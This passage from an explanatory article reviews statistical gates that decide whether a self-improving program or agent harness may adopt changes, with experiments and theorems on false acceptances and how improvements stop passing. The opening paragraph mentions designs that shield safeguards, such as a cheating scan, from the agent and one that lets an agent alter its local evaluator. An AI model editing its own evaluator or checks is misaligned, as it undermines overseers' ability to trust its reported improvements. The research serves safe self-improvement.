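Other recent designs draw a similar boundary around the agent's harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model). *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lets an agent edit its harness but keeps all the safeguards, including isolated test environments and a scan for cheating, in parts the agent cannot modify. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) is less strict and allows changes to the local evaluator, but only when it disagrees with the real-world one.

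### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues' first experiment used Simpson's rule, a standard method of estimating an integral by dividing the interval into pieces. The program chose among seven settings for the number of pieces. Its score was the share of 36 integrals that it estimated to within 0.001. In each of 40 rounds, it tried a nearby setting on eight randomly drawn integrals. The simplest policy adopted any setting that did better on those eight, while the others required further confirmation. The table gives results from 2,000 runs of each policy.

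| Policy | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt after the first eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirm each candidate at the 5% level | none | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirm within SGM's lifetime budget | none | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject every change | none | 47.2% | 0 |

SGM avoided the false acceptances but needed about nine times as many comparisons as the simplest policy, and its final score was only 1.8 points higher. Confirming each candidate at the 5 per cent level worked just as well and needed slightly fewer comparisons. The experiment supports confirming candidates on fresh examples, but it doesn't show a benefit from the lifetime budget. When the required accuracy was 0.0001, even the simplest policy made no false acceptances, and it reached the same final score as SGM with about a third of the comparisons.

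The second experiment used artificial candidates known to be beneficial, neutral or harmful. Wu and colleagues ran four versions of it 2,000 times each. SGM falsely accepted a candidate in 0.15 to 0.20 per cent of runs, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent for confirming each candidate at the 5 per cent level.

SGM nevertheless ended with a lower score than the 5 per cent rule in all four versions. In one version, where the largest possible gain was 0.10, SGM accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run and the 5 per cent rule accepted 1.30. Their final scores were 0.031 and 0.121, respectively.

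Nearly all the mistakes that SGM avoided were acceptances of candidates that made no difference, which the strict criterion counts as errors. Even the 5 per cent rule accepted a harmful change in at most one of the 2,000 runs of each version. In this experiment, SGM gave up useful changes mainly to avoid accepting changes that had no effect.

The third experiment trained an image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each round, the program trained three copies of the incumbent at different learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. It picked the copy that did best on development images and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of about 50,000 images.

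- **First attempt.** The candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954. Its accuracy was 11.9 points higher, and the gate accepted it.
- **Second attempt.** The candidate had gained 0.43 points on the development images. In the confirmation test, it alone was right on 401 draws and the incumbent alone on 405, a difference of −0.016 points. The gate rejected it.

The test uses only the draws on which one version was right and the other wrong. A candidate that is no better should be right on at most about half of these, but the first candidate was right on 81 per cent.

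On another 12,804 images not used in these decisions, the accepted model raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. About 3.4 points of this gain could have come from extra training alone, since a copy trained for as long at the original learning rate reached 68.8 per cent. The rejected candidate was 0.04 points better than the incumbent on these images, so the experiment does not show that it was harmful. The 5 per cent rule would also have rejected that candidate.

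A single run with two attempts shows that the procedure can work in practice, but it cannot show how often the gate makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues also reviewed their earlier results on CIFAR-10 (another image dataset) and LunarLander (a simulated landing task). They no longer count the reported acceptances as certified, because the plotted lower bounds were below zero.

### Why small improvements stop passing

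As the error level falls, a candidate needs stronger evidence to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect on a candidate with a true gain of 0.10, which wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. They allowed at most 512 comparisons per attempt and compared their betting test with the best result any test could achieve.

| Attempt | Error level | Chance of passing the betting test | Best possible chance |
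|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt, at a constant 5% level | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First, within the lifetime budget | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The betting test is part of the problem, since it misses many improvements that a better test would catch. But by the tenth attempt, even the best test would miss more than 85 per cent of improvements. A preliminary check on four examples reduces the chance of acceptance further, because only 39 per cent of these candidates pass it.

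Feng and colleagues described this problem earlier, using the statisticians' term "alpha-death". Their solution limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window, such as the last 15 steps. Once an attempt leaves the window, its share of the budget can be used again. The simulated rule allowed an average of 0.2 bad approvals per window, so it could allow about two over 150 steps. This avoids a steady loss of power but gives up the lifetime guarantee.

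Another of their rules gives the manufacturer more budget whenever it shows that a version is better than the last benchmark, an earlier version that passed the same kind of test. The rule rewards new benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise earn budget by switching back and forth between two acceptable versions. Feng and colleagues concluded that neither rule could control errors indefinitely without losing many improvements. They suggested that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic gate in between.

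### Whether progress has to end

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* examines whether a gate can limit its total risk and still accept good changes forever. It keeps the condition from the first section, that the false acceptance rates have a finite total, and adds a second, that the chances of accepting a good change add up to infinity.

The paper's main theorem concerns gates that use measured features to classify proposals as safe or unsafe. If the features of safe and unsafe proposals overlap enough, even the best classifier misses some safe changes or accepts some unsafe ones. Let δₙ be the false acceptance rate at step n and TPRₙ the chance of accepting a safe change. The theorem uses the bound TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where C and β depend on the overlap and β is below 1. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, and the overlap meets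 a technical condition, then the sums of δₙ and TPRₙ over all steps are both finite.

The paper illustrates the loss with two overlapping bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. The gate is allowed an average of one false acceptance over all its decisions. Its chances of accepting a safe change then add up to at most 9.2 over 100 decisions, and at most 87 over a million.

SGM's budget of δ/[k(k+1)] falls fast enough for this theorem to apply, so SGM may stop improving as well. Wu and colleagues claim only that controlling errors over a lifetime does not by itself end progress.

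The difference lies in how much evidence the gate can collect about each candidate. The theorem assumes a fixed amount of overlap, as if the gate had to judge each proposal from one set of measurements. SGM can run more comparisons, and the results for good and useless candidates overlap less as the number grows. For a fixed-size test of a candidate with gain μ, Wu and colleagues give this sufficient number of comparisons:

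n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

Here β is the acceptable chance of missing the improvement, not the exponent in the previous theorem. For a gain of 0.10 and an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, about 2,000 comparisons are enough at the first attempt, 3,300 at the tenth and 5,800 at the thousandth. If the program can run this slowly growing number of comparisons, the chance of accepting a candidate with this gain stays at 80 per cent or more. The total risk also stays within the budget, so the gate meets both conditions.

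Wu and colleagues reach a conclusion much like the theorem's for a fixed limit on the number of comparisons. Their Proposition 1 assumes that every test result is at most C times as likely for the actual candidate as for one with no gain. The probability of acceptance at attempt k is then at most C × αₖ, and the expected number of acceptances over the machine's lifetime is at most C × δ. The machine therefore almost certainly stops accepting changes at some point.

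The result gives little indication of when this happens. With 512 win-or-loss comparisons, C can be as large as 2⁵¹², so the limit is far too high to be useful.

The two results also differ in the budgets they cover. Proposition 1 applies to any budget with a finite total, but bell curves violate its assumption, because an extreme enough measurement can favour one curve over the other by any factor. With bell curves, a budget that shrinks very slowly, such as one proportional to 1/(n ln² n), may let the gate meet both conditions. *Information-Theoretic Limits* acknowledges this exception, but its limit of 87 for a million decisions still applies.

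The same paper recommends replacing classifiers with gates that prove safety. Its example starts from a program known to be safe and calculates how far its parameters can move before the program might become unsafe. The gate accepts any change within that distance. If the calculation is right, the gate accepts no unsafe changes, and it could accept about 500,000 changes over a million decisions.

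Those 500,000 changes need not include any improvements. In the paper's test on the language model GPT-2, a change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. This is a non-inferiority test with a very large margin and a fixed reference. It limits the total damage, but it can accept changes forever without the model improving. Its guarantee also depends on an estimate of how quickly changes to the parameters affect perplexity.

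### Less room for improvement

SGM's score cannot go above 1, so no program can make more than ten improvements of 0.10. An endless series of improvements must include smaller and smaller gains, and halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in the formula above. Over a long run, this can increase the number of comparisons much more than the shrinking budget does.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study this problem for agents that rewrite their own harnesses. Their first rule requires a minimum gain from the tasks the agent fails and limits the average change on the tasks where it succeeds. Each accepted update comes with a lower bound on its gain, and with high probability the total improvement is at least the sum of these bounds.

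This rule can block a candidate that solves every failed task and does no harm elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails 8 per cent of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 10 points on the other 92 per cent. The rule treats the whole allowance as a possible loss, which comes to 9.2 points overall. Solving every failed task would gain only 8 points, so no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues' second rule estimates each candidate's actual losses instead, so it can accept such a candidate if there is enough evidence.

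More evidence is still needed as the agent approaches a perfect score. Cai and colleagues prove that, in their model and for a fixed failure rate, the worst-case expected number of test runs grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the distance from a perfect score. This bound holds for any reliable test that accepts the improvement at least half the time.

They also tested how often a lack of evidence blocks useful changes. A language model produced 288 proposed changes to a harness for solving problems from DS-1000, a collection of data-science programming tasks. The gate tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings and accepted only two. In a separate check with repeated runs, between 26 and 39 per cent of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model had generated them. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the 39 per cent estimate is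 14 to 65 per cent.

One rejected proposal had a target gain of at least 0.05 from previously failed tasks. The gate estimated a gain of 0.146 but rejected the change because the lower bound was only 0.038. Further runs on the separate tasks gave a lower bound of 0.055, which met the target.
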